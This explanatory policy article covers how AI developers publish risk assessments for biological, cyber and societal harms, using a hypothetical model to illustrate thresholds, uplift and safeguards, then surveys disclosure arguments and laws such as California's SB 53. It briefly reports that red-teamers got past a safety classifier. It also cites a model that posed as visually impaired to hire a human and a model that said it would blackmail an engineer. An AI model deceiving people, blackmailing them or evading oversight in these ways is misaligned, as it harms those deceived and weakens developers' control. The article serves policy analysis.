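# Publishing AI Model Risk Assessments: What Companies Should Disclose About Biological, Cyber and Societal Harms

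## What is a published model risk assessment?

A model risk assessment is an AI developer's written judgement of how much harm one of its models could contribute to, with the evidence for that judgement. For example, a company might conclude that its chatbot would give little real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and describe the tests behind that conclusion. Most published assessments appear in a system card, the report that a developer releases with a new model to describe its abilities, tests, safeguards and limits. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, use that name. Google prefers "model card" and Microsoft "transparency note" (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, *Blueprints of Trust*, 2025).

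The assessments cover harms that a general-purpose model could make easier or more common: biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, and damage to society such as discrimination or manipulation. The company that wants to sell the model usually chooses the tests, runs most of them, and decides which results to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compare this to companies "checking their own homework" and note that public information rarely shows the exact test conditions or whether the company played down a bad result. A published assessment is therefore of little use unless readers can follow its reasoning from beginning to end.

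### From threat to decision

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron. Heron does not exist, and its scores serve only to make the steps concrete.

The company starts with a threat model, a description of who could cause which harm with the model, and by what steps. One of Heron's threat models concerns a person with an undergraduate degree in biology who wants to produce a known pathogen. This person can find the published literature but fails in the lab because nobody is there to explain why an experiment went wrong. The company therefore needs to test whether Heron can explain failed experiments. Without the threat model, it might instead report that Heron scored 85% on a university biology exam, and readers could not tell whether that score is alarming, because textbook knowledge is not what this person lacks.

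The capability evaluation comes next. It tests whether a model can do something that would matter for a given harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, describes several ways to use such tests. The cheapest is to compare Heron with an older model that the company has already judged safe. If Heron is weaker, that comparison may be enough. Otherwise, the company can test for a specific skill whose absence, experts think, holds attackers back. For Heron, that test consists of 200 questions about failed laboratory work. The most expensive option is a simulation in which novices work through a harmless stand-in for a long stretch of the attack, some with the model and some without.

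Heron scores 12% on the 200 questions, and most of its misses are refusals. The company then tests a version without the refusal training, lets it search the literature and gives it several attempts at each question, and the score rises to 71%. This work is called elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, fine-tuning (extra training) and a computing budget to draw out a model's full ability. A company that skipped it could report the 12% in good faith. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) observe in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, that readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, weak elicitation or safeguards that the testers left on.

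The company also runs the simulation with sixty novices. Eighteen of the thirty who have Heron finish the task, compared with nine of the thirty who have only the internet. This difference of 30 percentage points is Heron's uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful or proxy task with the model than with other available tools. With groups this small, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 54 points, and a good report would include that range. Uplift also depends on which tools the comparison group has. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, notes that OpenAI has defined one of its biological thresholds against the tools available in 2021 and that Google DeepMind has used a baseline without generative AI. If Heron's comparison group also had last year's chatbots, the uplift might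 shrink to five points.

A score is of little use for a decision until the company compares it with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its own published policy requires stronger safeguards or a different decision. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Heron's maker has a similar threshold and wrote down before testing that a gain of 20 points would count as significant. Heron's gain was 30, so the company treats it as having crossed the threshold. If the company had not fixed the number beforehand, it could have decided after seeing the result that only a gain of 40 was significant. Real thresholds are usually less specific than Heron's. Anthropic concedes that it cannot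 yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed one.

Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as refusals, access limits and monitoring. Heron's main safeguard is a classifier, a second program that reads conversations and blocks those about producing pathogens. It stops 98% of the harmful requests in a test set. The company then pays outside specialists to attack the classifier, a practice known as red-teaming, and after forty hours they find a way to phrase questions that gets through. If a report lists the classifier but omits the red-teaming result, readers can't judge how well it withstands a deliberate attack.

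Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the company's safeguards. For Heron, it includes the risk that a patient attacker finds another phrasing that gets past the classifier, or that a thief steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and runs it without the classifier. A company that leaves out residual risk is assuming that a model with safeguards is safe. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some company policies prescribe a set of safeguards for each threshold, while others require a second assessment of overall risk with the safeguards in place.

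Residual risk is easy to confuse with marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other models and tools already make possible. If a rival's chatbot already gives novices the same help, Heron's marginal risk is small even though its residual risk may be large. Low marginal risk is some reason to release Heron, since withholding it would protect few people. But every company can make the same argument about every other company's models, and the total risk keeps growing. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging significant absolute risk even where its own marginal contribution is limited. It also requires its board and a separate oversight trust to approve a risk report when marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

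Finally, the company decides to release Heron to the public with the classifier on, and to give vetted laboratories a version with fewer blocks. The report should say why the company thinks the benefits justify the residual risk. Otherwise readers can see the measurements but can't tell whether any result would have stopped the release.

Some of Heron's evidence should probably stay private. Publishing the 200 questions with Heron's best answers would create an information hazard, which is true information that could enable harm if it spread. Naming an obscure pathogen on which Heron did unusually well would be an attention hazard. It would teach nobody a technique, but the publicity could point ill-intentioned people to a possibility they had overlooked. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend attestation, in which an independent party states that it has seen the withheld material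 and reports what it concluded. For example, a government AI institute might read all 200 questions and state in Heron's system card that they are difficult and fit the threat model.

### Five documents that are easy to confuse

The steps of this argument are rarely all in one document, so a reader who wants to check Heron's release may need several. Companies and journalists sometimes mix up the documents' names.

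| Document | Who writes it | When | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer, with approval from its leadership | Before the releases it governs, with later revisions | Which dangerous abilities will the company test for, and what will it do if it finds one? |
| System card | The developer, often with results from outside testers | With a new model | What can this model do, and how did the company test and protect it? |
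| Periodic risk report | The developer, sometimes with outside review | Every few months | How much risk do the company's current models pose together? |
| Misuse report | The developer's staff who look for abuse | After release, once they have found some | What have people tried to do with the models? |
| Incident report | The developer or an outside investigator | After a particular failure | What went wrong, and why? |

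A safety framework contains rules and promises, so readers can't learn from it whether Heron is dangerous. Companies also revise their frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023 and the ninth in July 2026, so a reader has to check a system card against the version in force when the model was released.

The periodic risk report is the newest of the five and the most like a system card. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, separately from model releases. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models, as well as models used only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Heron's system card would report the novice trial, while in a periodic risk report the company would assess the combined risk from Heron, its predecessors and an unreleased successor, given the safeguards in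 place that month, and whether the benefits justify that risk.

Misuse reports and incident reports provide a different kind of evidence because they describe events. If criminals use Heron to write fraudulent emails and the company closes their accounts, that belongs in a misuse report. If Heron's classifier fails for six hours, or an employee leaks the weights, the company has an incident to report even if no criminal noticed. In its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes how it looks for misuse with classifiers, rules and content review, and how it uses what it learns to improve its defences. These reports can show that a threat model was wrong, but not that misuse is rare, since a company only describes the misuse it caught.

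### Where the reports came from

The earliest forerunner of these documents, the model card, did not concern weapons. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers attach a record of one or two pages to every trained model they release. They had in mind failures like the one Joy Buolamwini encountered as a graduate student at MIT, when commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. A single accuracy figure hides this disparity, so Mitchell, Wu and colleagues asked for results broken down by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and sex together. The card had nine sections, which covered intended uses, evaluation data and ethical considerations, among other topics. It also listed unsuitable uses, which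 they compared to warning labels on food and toys. Their worked examples were a smile detector and a program that flags toxic comments.

That format is designed for a user who wants the model to work and may be let down. A weapons assessment has to measure how well the model works for someone who should not have it, which depends on more than the model. Heron's classifier, for instance, is a separate program that a card about Heron alone would leave out. Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalising the wider idea of a system card, on the argument that risk arises from data, model and product together. Assessments also came to cover more dangers. Before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI had outside testers probe the model for help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, for cyber risk, for risks from tool use and for an ability to copy itself.

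Public reporting became a formal promise in July 2023, when seven companies agreed to the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The opening principles include a duty to assess "biological, cybersecurity, and societal risks" and to make the results public. The sixth commitment more specifically calls for companies to publish a report for every significant new public release, covering safety evaluations, limitations, the results of adversarial testing, and societal risks "such as fairness and bias". Companies would include dangerous-capability tests only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company whose new model only matched GPT-4 did not have to publish a report.

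Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East went further in May 2024, when they signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks", to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to proceed only if residual risk stayed below them, which in the extreme case meant not developing or deploying the model at all. These commitments supplied most of the links in Heron's chain. They also widened the exception by letting companies withhold commercially sensitive details, as well as those that would increase risk, if the damage from disclosure was out of proportion to the benefit to society. In return, companies were to share more of what they withheld with trusted parties such as their home governments. Both sets of promises were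 voluntary, though some jurisdictions have since made parts of them law.

### Why biological, cyber and societal harms share a report

The White House commitments grouped biological, cyber and societal harms together. There is a practical case for doing so, because all three can come from the same general-purpose model, its developer can look for signs of each before release, and most of the people who would be harmed have no say in whether it is released. The harms otherwise have little in common, and a method that suits one can fail badly on another.

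Biological harm is rare but could be enormous. Anthropic defines its threshold for novel weapons by events with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. There have been very few past attacks, and nobody can wait for the harm to occur to check a forecast, so a report has to rely on threat models and proxy tests like Heron's novice trial.

Cyberattacks happen every day, so a company can compare its predictions with real cases. Some of the damage can also be repaired. If Heron finds a flaw in a popular program, the maker can issue a fix, although many machines will run the old version for months. The same skill can help both attackers and defenders. The White House commitments acknowledge that cyber abilities could have useful defensive applications and might be appropriate to include in a system, and it is hard to imagine a similar statement about pathogen production.

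Societal harm is diffuse, and it often involves no attacker. Suppose Heron rates job applicants slightly lower when their names suggest a particular ethnic group. In a test, that is a small statistical difference, but it becomes a serious harm if thousands of employers use Heron to sort applications. The developer may not know before release whether they will. Brundage and colleagues also include effects that emerge from use itself, such as addiction to AI or the facilitation of self-harm. It is hard to set a capability threshold for any of these.

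Safety frameworks reflect the difficulty of assessing societal harms. In the table of covered threats that METR compiled from twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, biological weapons and cyberattacks appear in nearly every row, while only Google DeepMind, Cohere and NVIDIA list anything close to a societal harm, such as manipulation or unlawful discrimination. Anthropic leaves such concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, but its criteria for severe harm include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Those criteria are hard to apply to a hiring tool that denies a hundred thousand people fair consideration, because the harm doesn't come from a single incident.

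## Why publish one, and why not?

Heron's maker could carry out its whole assessment and keep it secret, so anyone arguing for publication has to show what outsiders can add.

### What outsiders can add

The simplest argument for publishing is that it helps catch mistakes. Developers write their reports on tight commercial schedules, with several in-house teams and outside evaluators involved, so some of their conclusions will be wrong. Outside readers who can see how a company reached a conclusion will find some of these errors. For example, a biologist who saw how many refusals contributed to Heron's low first score would ask for another test. Publishing therefore makes a bad release decision less likely, or at least easier to correct. McCaslin and colleagues make a similar argument in STREAM.

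But readers can only check what a report contains. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI turned a multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into open-ended questions when it tested its o3 model. This made the test harder and more realistic, but anyone who missed the change would have compared o3's score with the wrong numbers. Even a detailed report may not let outsiders repeat a test, because the company may have used private questions or a private version of the model, so they are probably better at finding bad inferences than bad measurements.

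Governments and defenders also need to hear about dangerous abilities early so that they have time to prepare. If Heron can coach a novice through a failed experiment, other companies' models will probably do the same before long, and countermeasures such as better screening of DNA orders are slow to arrange. McCaslin and colleagues add that good evidence helps prevent excessive caution, which matters if Heron turns out to be harmless.

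A private warning to the government might not reach many of the people who need to prepare, because they work in hospitals, at DNA suppliers or on volunteer software projects, and nobody has a list of them all. Timing is a bigger weakness in the argument for publishing. A system card released on the same day as its model gives defenders no head start on that model. A forecast would be more useful, and McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to include predictions about near-term performance, but would-be attackers could read those predictions too.

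Companies can also learn from one another, because testing for dangerous abilities is a young field and each developer has experience that others lack. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company with long experience of red-teaming, which could help others design their own procedures. If companies share such methods, everyone's tests should improve. The objection is that rivals get for free the work that one company paid for. But that company also benefits when its rivals test better, because an attack that used a rival's badly tested model would probably damage trust in the whole industry.

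Finally, outsiders can hold a company to what it has published. A journalist or a court can compare a dated statement with what the company later did, and a company that expects this has a reason to write only what it can defend. Anthropic used a version of this argument in 2025 to support SB 53, a California bill that would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and risk summaries. In a letter printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Anthropic argued that companies should face penalties for breaking their published commitments, and warned that without a common rule, competition could push companies to disclose less. The argument can be right even though Anthropic, which already published such reports, had an interest in making its rivals do the same.

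A company can also rewrite its promises. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the periodic report for August 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects any leading developer to do so if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless. He may well be right, but critics can complain that a company has moved a threshold only if they know where it used to be.

### Lessons from drugs, cars and cigarettes

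McCaslin and colleagues support their case with scandals from other industries. Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market, which exposed many patients to serious cardiovascular risk. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions data and tests for its diesel cars. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, goes into more detail on oil and tobacco. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. Cigarette makers confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, then spent years encouraging doubt about it.

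These cases show that a company can know something alarming about its product, profit from the public's ignorance and keep quiet for a long time, but not that AI companies are doing so. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly say they aren't claiming that the motives match. The cases are also a biased sample, because a company that published a worrying result early and withdrew its product would attract less attention. Vioxx is famous because the concealment came to light after patients had taken the drug for years.

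Not all the cases favour publication. Merck's supports it best, because doctors and patients lacked data that the company had. Volkswagen's figures were false, so a duty to publish more of them would only have given buyers more false figures, and someone else had to measure the exhaust. Independent studies linking smoking to lung cancer were already public in the 1950s, and the tobacco industry still managed to confuse people. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary but insufficient, and that somebody independent has to verify companies' claims.

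The analogies are weakest for biological risk. Researchers could study patients who had taken Vioxx, and engineers could test a Volkswagen on the road. If Heron's maker understates how much Heron would help a bioterrorist, contrary evidence may not appear until an attack, and even an attack might not provide it.

The comparison with clinical trials is more modest and more useful. CONSORT is a set of guidelines on what a clinical trial report should contain. McCaslin and colleagues cite it as a reporting standard that helped a field with similar problems, although they warn that not every lesson will carry over to AI. A reader with a checklist will notice if a company doesn't say whether it tested Heron with the safeguards on. But a checklist can't fix a bad test, and STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting. The comparison is also imperfect because a pill stays the same after its trial,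 while Heron's maker can give Heron new tools a week after publishing.

### Secrets, lawsuits and cost

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, CCIA and TechNet, objected to SB 53 over trade secrets. Publishing a detailed assessment could help competitors and criminals by revealing how a company builds and protects its models. The bill let companies black out trade secrets if they justified doing so, but the associations wanted no duty to disclose such material at all.

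However, readers can judge most of a risk assessment without learning valuable secrets. A competitor who reads the result of the novice trial learns nothing about how to build Heron. Kolt and colleagues propose a similar limit for incident reports shared with other developers, which would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. The objection is stronger for the details of elicitation and safeguards, where a company may have a lead over its rivals or a weakness that an attacker could use.

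Legal liability is a more serious problem because it can discourage testing as well as reporting. If the company publishes evidence that Heron helps novices make pathogens, and someone later uses Heron in an attack, the victims' lawyers will start with the system card. A company that foresees this may choose not to run the novice trial. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a legal duty to disclose safety tests could deter some developers from testing rigorously.

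Bommasani and colleagues reply that openness can reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits. The tobacco companies hid their research and ended up with a settlement that cost an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. A developer whose sound practices had been independently verified could use its published record in its defence. This should reassure a developer that expects good results, but one that expects bad results may still do better by not running the tests. A law could prevent this by requiring the tests as well as the reports. Kolt and colleagues also suggest safe harbours, which are rules that protect companies from liability for taking part in a reporting scheme, but a very broad one could leave an injured person with nobody to sue.

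Reports also take time and money. The three business groups complained that SB 53 could impose a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, and that reporting to the state every three months was unnecessary. Anthropic answered that the leading companies already did most of what the bill required, and that the bill exempted smaller ones. That is a fair reply on cost, but the business groups also argued that small developers can build risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Exempting small companies to save them money may therefore leave some risky models out of the reporting rules.

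A little delay might be useful in itself. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to state how long they had to interpret their results before release, and a company that would have to disclose that it had only two days might decide to take longer. The reports can also be hard to read. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages, and even Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents regularly, found it difficult.

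### When candour looks bad, and when it looks too good

A company that tests thoroughly and reports frankly can look more dangerous than one that does neither. For example, the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 cites cases of models evading human oversight, including GPT-4, which claimed to be a person with impaired vision while trying to hire someone to solve an anti-bot puzzle, and Claude 4, which indicated in an experiment that it would blackmail an engineer. The committee took both examples from the developers' own system cards, and it would have had no such examples from a company that never ran the tests.

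This gives developers a reason to stay silent as long as reporting is voluntary. If every developer had to report the same tests, readers could compare the results, and a missing result would look suspicious. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing companies' names from some of the reports that developers and outside experts receive, though they admit readers might guess the company from the tests it ran.

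When companies report common tests, they are tempted to improve the numbers readers compare without reducing the risk. McCaslin and colleagues note that some companies have tried out several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their models with rivals' outdated scores. Those were tests of general ability, but companies could do the same with safety tests. Mowshowitz points out that a company tends to manage whatever it knows it will measure, which can happen even if nobody sets out to cheat. Companies can reduce these problems by setting the pass mark before testing, as Heron's maker did, and by letting someone outside the company choose some of the questions. Keeping the report private doesn't help, because a company can overstate its own safety just as easily in a private report.

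Even when the tests are sound and the results are reassuring, readers may conclude too much from them. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, warning that its focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A similar worry applies to published reports. The committee observed that system cards vary so much in detail that some models can look safer than others when they aren't. Companies can reduce this danger by stating what they did not test and how much risk remains, although this will help careful readers more than people who see only the word "low" in the summary.

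The opposite complaint is that companies publish frightening findings to advertise their models. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (September 2026), Combs mentioned accusations that AI companies were "generating panic to display how powerful their models are". He doesn't name the accusers or give their evidence, but their reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A model that could help to build a weapon must be very capable, and customers and investors want capable models, so a company gains when people think its model is dangerous. On this reasoning, readers should discount the company's warnings.

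This view has some merit, because companies choose what to publish and outsiders often can't check it. Combs quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic's claims about misuse "cannot be verified". Anthropic's August report also revealed an internal model that Mowshowitz thought was probably the best in the world. Customers can't buy it, but the news probably helps Anthropic's reputation. If companies do exaggerate, people may learn to ignore them. A policy brief from Harvard's Taubman Center warns that city dwellers who get used to disregarding government alerts may miss an accurate one.

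However, the August report also contained admissions that would make terrible advertising. Anthropic disclosed that some contractors' traffic had run without its biological classifiers for almost a year before it noticed the mistake. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind, partly because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it could have kept quiet. He adds that the company may have left out the worst without saying so. The advertising theory explains boasts about a model's abilities much better than admissions of carelessness. Even if a company has a selfish reason to publish a warning, the warning may be correct.

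### Does disclosure change what companies do?

Most arguments for publishing assume that someone will react to what a company publishes. Other fields have required disclosure for decades, with mixed results. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analysed eighteen disclosure policies and concluded that such policies are "frequently ineffective or counterproductive". The information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people who might have used it.

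Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, explain how disclosure is supposed to work. A law makes an organisation publish information, and people notice it, understand it and change what they do. The organisation notices that change and responds, ideally by reducing the harm. The process can fail at any of these steps. It works best when information reaches people as they are making a decision, in a form they can use, and when their choices matter to the organisation.

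Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County meet these conditions well. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to display an A, B or C in the window. Early research found that restaurants with a C lost revenue, that hygiene improved and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. State rules that made hospitals disclose medical errors achieved much less. Telling an error from other bad outcomes often took an expert investigation. Most patients ignored the report cards, and many had little choice of hospital. Labels on hazardous chemicals in workplaces also had little impact, partly because workers could not easily leave or do much to change their conditions.

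Disclosure can also lead companies to improve the published figures without reducing the harm. When American factories had to publish how many pounds of toxic chemicals they released, journalists wrote headlines about the "worst polluters". This encouraged managers to cut pounds, regardless of how dangerous the chemicals were. Some companies may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were more toxic, and others only changed how they estimated their releases. Even so, Fung and colleagues report that total releases fell. Manufacturers had promised drastic cuts nearly a year before the first figures came out, which suggests that the prospect of publishing can be enough to change a company's behavior.

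Unlike a restaurant grade, a biological risk assessment gives customers little reason to choose one product over another. Someone choosing between Heron and a rival chatbot wants good answers to their own questions, and gets almost no personal benefit from a lower chance that a stranger will make a pathogen. Avoiding Heron wouldn't protect them either, because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, individuals can't meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society.

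Mortgage lending is a better parallel. A 1975 federal law, which Congress strengthened in 1989, requires American banks to disclose their lending by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Advocacy groups used the figures to build public cases against particular banks. Regulators considered them when a bank asked for permission to merge, so a poor record could put that permission at risk. Fung and colleagues rate this system as highly effective and cite research that it improved minorities' access to mortgages in the 1990s. The people who used the data understood it and had some power over the banks.

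Some readers of Heron's system card would have this kind of power, depending on the harm. A software company that learns Heron is good at finding flaws can check its own products sooner. An employer who sees that Heron marks down applicants with certain names can buy a different tool, and campaigners can put pressure on employers who don't. For biological risk, governments are probably the only readers with much power. Bommasani and colleagues concede that the effects of transparency are often diffuse, indirect and hard to measure. For now, the belief that publishing makes AI companies behave better rests mostly on reasoning and experience in other industries.

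### Telling only the government

If governments are best able to act on risk assessments, perhaps companies should report only to them. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a middle position in 2024. Governments would receive the most information, including details of models still in training. Other developers and independent experts would receive test results, accounts of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards, but not commercially sensitive details of how companies build their models. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any, so none could simply take what others had learned.

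Under this arrangement, Heron's maker would tell a government institute about its training data, the novice trial and the classifier. Participating rivals would hear only about the trial and the classifier. The company would protect most of its trade secrets and avoid most bad publicity, and fewer people would see details that could help an attacker. To discourage companies from dropping out of a voluntary scheme, Kolt and colleagues suggest that each could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as it reported in good faith.

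Kolt and colleagues admit that a technique for making a model behave well can be both a safety measure and a commercial advantage, so it isn't obvious who should hear about it. Their approach also requires governments to have strong security, technical skill, legal authority and independence, and many would have to build much of this capacity first. The business groups that objected to SB 53 worried that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the reports companies sent to the state. A more basic problem is that a government might read an alarming report and do nothing, and the public would never know.

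Confidential reporting therefore works better as an addition to public reports than as a replacement. It preserves much of the early warning and the exchange of methods, but it excludes most of the outside critics who might spot a bad inference, and it leaves no public record for holding a company accountable. Even if Heron's maker shows its test questions only to a government institute, it should publish its reasons for thinking Heron is safe enough to release, because the public bears the risk of a mistake.

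## What must companies publish by law or by promise?

If Heron is large enough, California law requires its maker to publish a summary of the risk assessment. To offer Heron in Europe, the company must also send officials there a much fuller account, most of which the public may never read. New York will add duties similar to California's in January 2027.

| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | New York RAISE Act |
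|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Those that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, presumed to be models above 10²⁵ operations | Large developers, on a test close to California's |
| Harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and other systemic risks the developer finds | Catastrophic harms, defined much as in California |
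| Required contents | Summaries of risk assessments, their results, outside evaluators' role and other steps taken | Full reasoning for release, test results, safeguards and outside evaluators' reports | A safety framework and a report for each new model |
| Readers | The public; a state office receives summaries about internal use | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary at most | The public; a state office receives incident reports |
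| Timing | By release; about every three months for internal use | By release, with later updates | By release, from 1 January 2027 |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, anything another law protects | From the public summary: commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Similar to California's |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

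### What SB 53 requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sorts developers into two tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, is a "frontier developer". When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report, but the required disclosures don't show whether the model is dangerous. They cover the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

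A developer with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A system card that contains all this satisfies the law, so companies that already published good system cards had little to add.

A summary can be very short. Heron's maker could probably comply by stating that it ran a novice trial, found significant uplift, hired outside red-teamers and added a classifier, without disclosing that the uplift was 30 points or what tools the comparison group had. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in its analysis that the bill set no specific standards for these disclosures. Companies only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks.

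The company must publish the report by the time it releases the model, and another whenever it substantially modifies the model. The statute largely leaves the company to decide whether a change is substantial, such as Heron's maker giving it powerful new tools a week after release. The company must explain in its safety framework how it decides.

That framework is probably the most important document under SB 53, because a large developer must obey it as well as publish it. The company can still change the framework, which it must review every year. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, which no official has to approve.

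For models it uses only internally, a company instead sends a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement, along with independent audits and a $10 million maximum penalty. If Heron's unreleased successor does most of the company's programming, the public can read how the company manages such risks in general but not what it found about that model.

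SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. The ban applies beyond the transparency report, so it could cover a blog post or an interview. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which protects honest mistakes but may also make careless ones hard to punish.

### Redactions and incidents

A company may redact material when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Nobody outside the company has to approve a redaction. A reader of Heron's report might learn that the company removed a paragraph about the classifier for reasons of public safety, but couldn't tell whether the paragraph would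 have helped an attacker or only embarrassed the company.

Companies can also easily avoid the redaction rule. They have to explain only what they remove from a document, and because the law asks only for summaries, they can often leave out an awkward detail from the start without explaining why.

Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But legislators narrowed the definition of that term before they passed the bill. If a thief steals Heron's weights, the company has to report the theft only once it results in death or injury. By then the warning may be of little use, since a thief could spend months building a weapon before anyone gets hurt. Loss of control over a model also counts only if it causes death or injury, although a separate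 provision covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still publish a basic report and tell the truth, but it faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

### Three harms under one definition

Nearly every duty in SB 53 depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer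 or user.

The law covers bioweapons fairly well. Suppose Heron explains to a novice why a culture keeps dying, and the novice eventually releases a pathogen that kills thousands. The company could argue that the explanation was not "expert-level", a term the law doesn't define, or that it falls under the exclusion for information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form. The exclusion would cover a paragraph that Heron copied from a textbook, but it would apply much less well to advice about one person's failed experiment, which no textbook contains. Another foundation model also doesn't count as a public source, so a company can't use the exclusion to dismiss a risk because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. This rules out one version of the marginal risk argument.

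Whether a cyberattack qualifies depends largely on how closely humans supervise the model. If Heron's agents shut down a hospital network on their own and cause $2 billion in damage, the attack qualifies. If a criminal gang directs Heron closely at every stage and does the same damage, it probably doesn't. Yet much of companies' testing is meant to find out how much a model could help human attackers. A gang that uses Heron to rob a hundred thousand small businesses of $20,000 each would also steal $2 billion, but the thefts would hardly count as a single incident, which the law requires. A fall in the value of a victim's shares doesn't count as damage under the law, however large it is.

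Widespread emotional dependence on a chatbot falls outside the definition. Suppose a million people come to rely on Heron so heavily that they withdraw from their families, and some of them kill themselves. Heron has not helped with a weapon, committed one of the listed crimes or escaped anyone's control, and the deaths come from many separate conversations. Even if Heron's maker knew this from its own research, the company could leave it out of its transparency report and still comply with SB 53.

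California has other laws for some of these harms. The California Attorney General's press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) lists two new ones, SB 1119 on children's safety with companion chatbots and SB 867 on toys that contain chatbots. These laws may protect many children, but dependence among adults would still fall outside the risk assessment that SB 53 makes public.

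### Europe asks for more, but publishes less

The EU AI Act covers more models than SB 53, since it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at a tenth of California's computing threshold. The Act's duties are binding, and companies can show that they meet them by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

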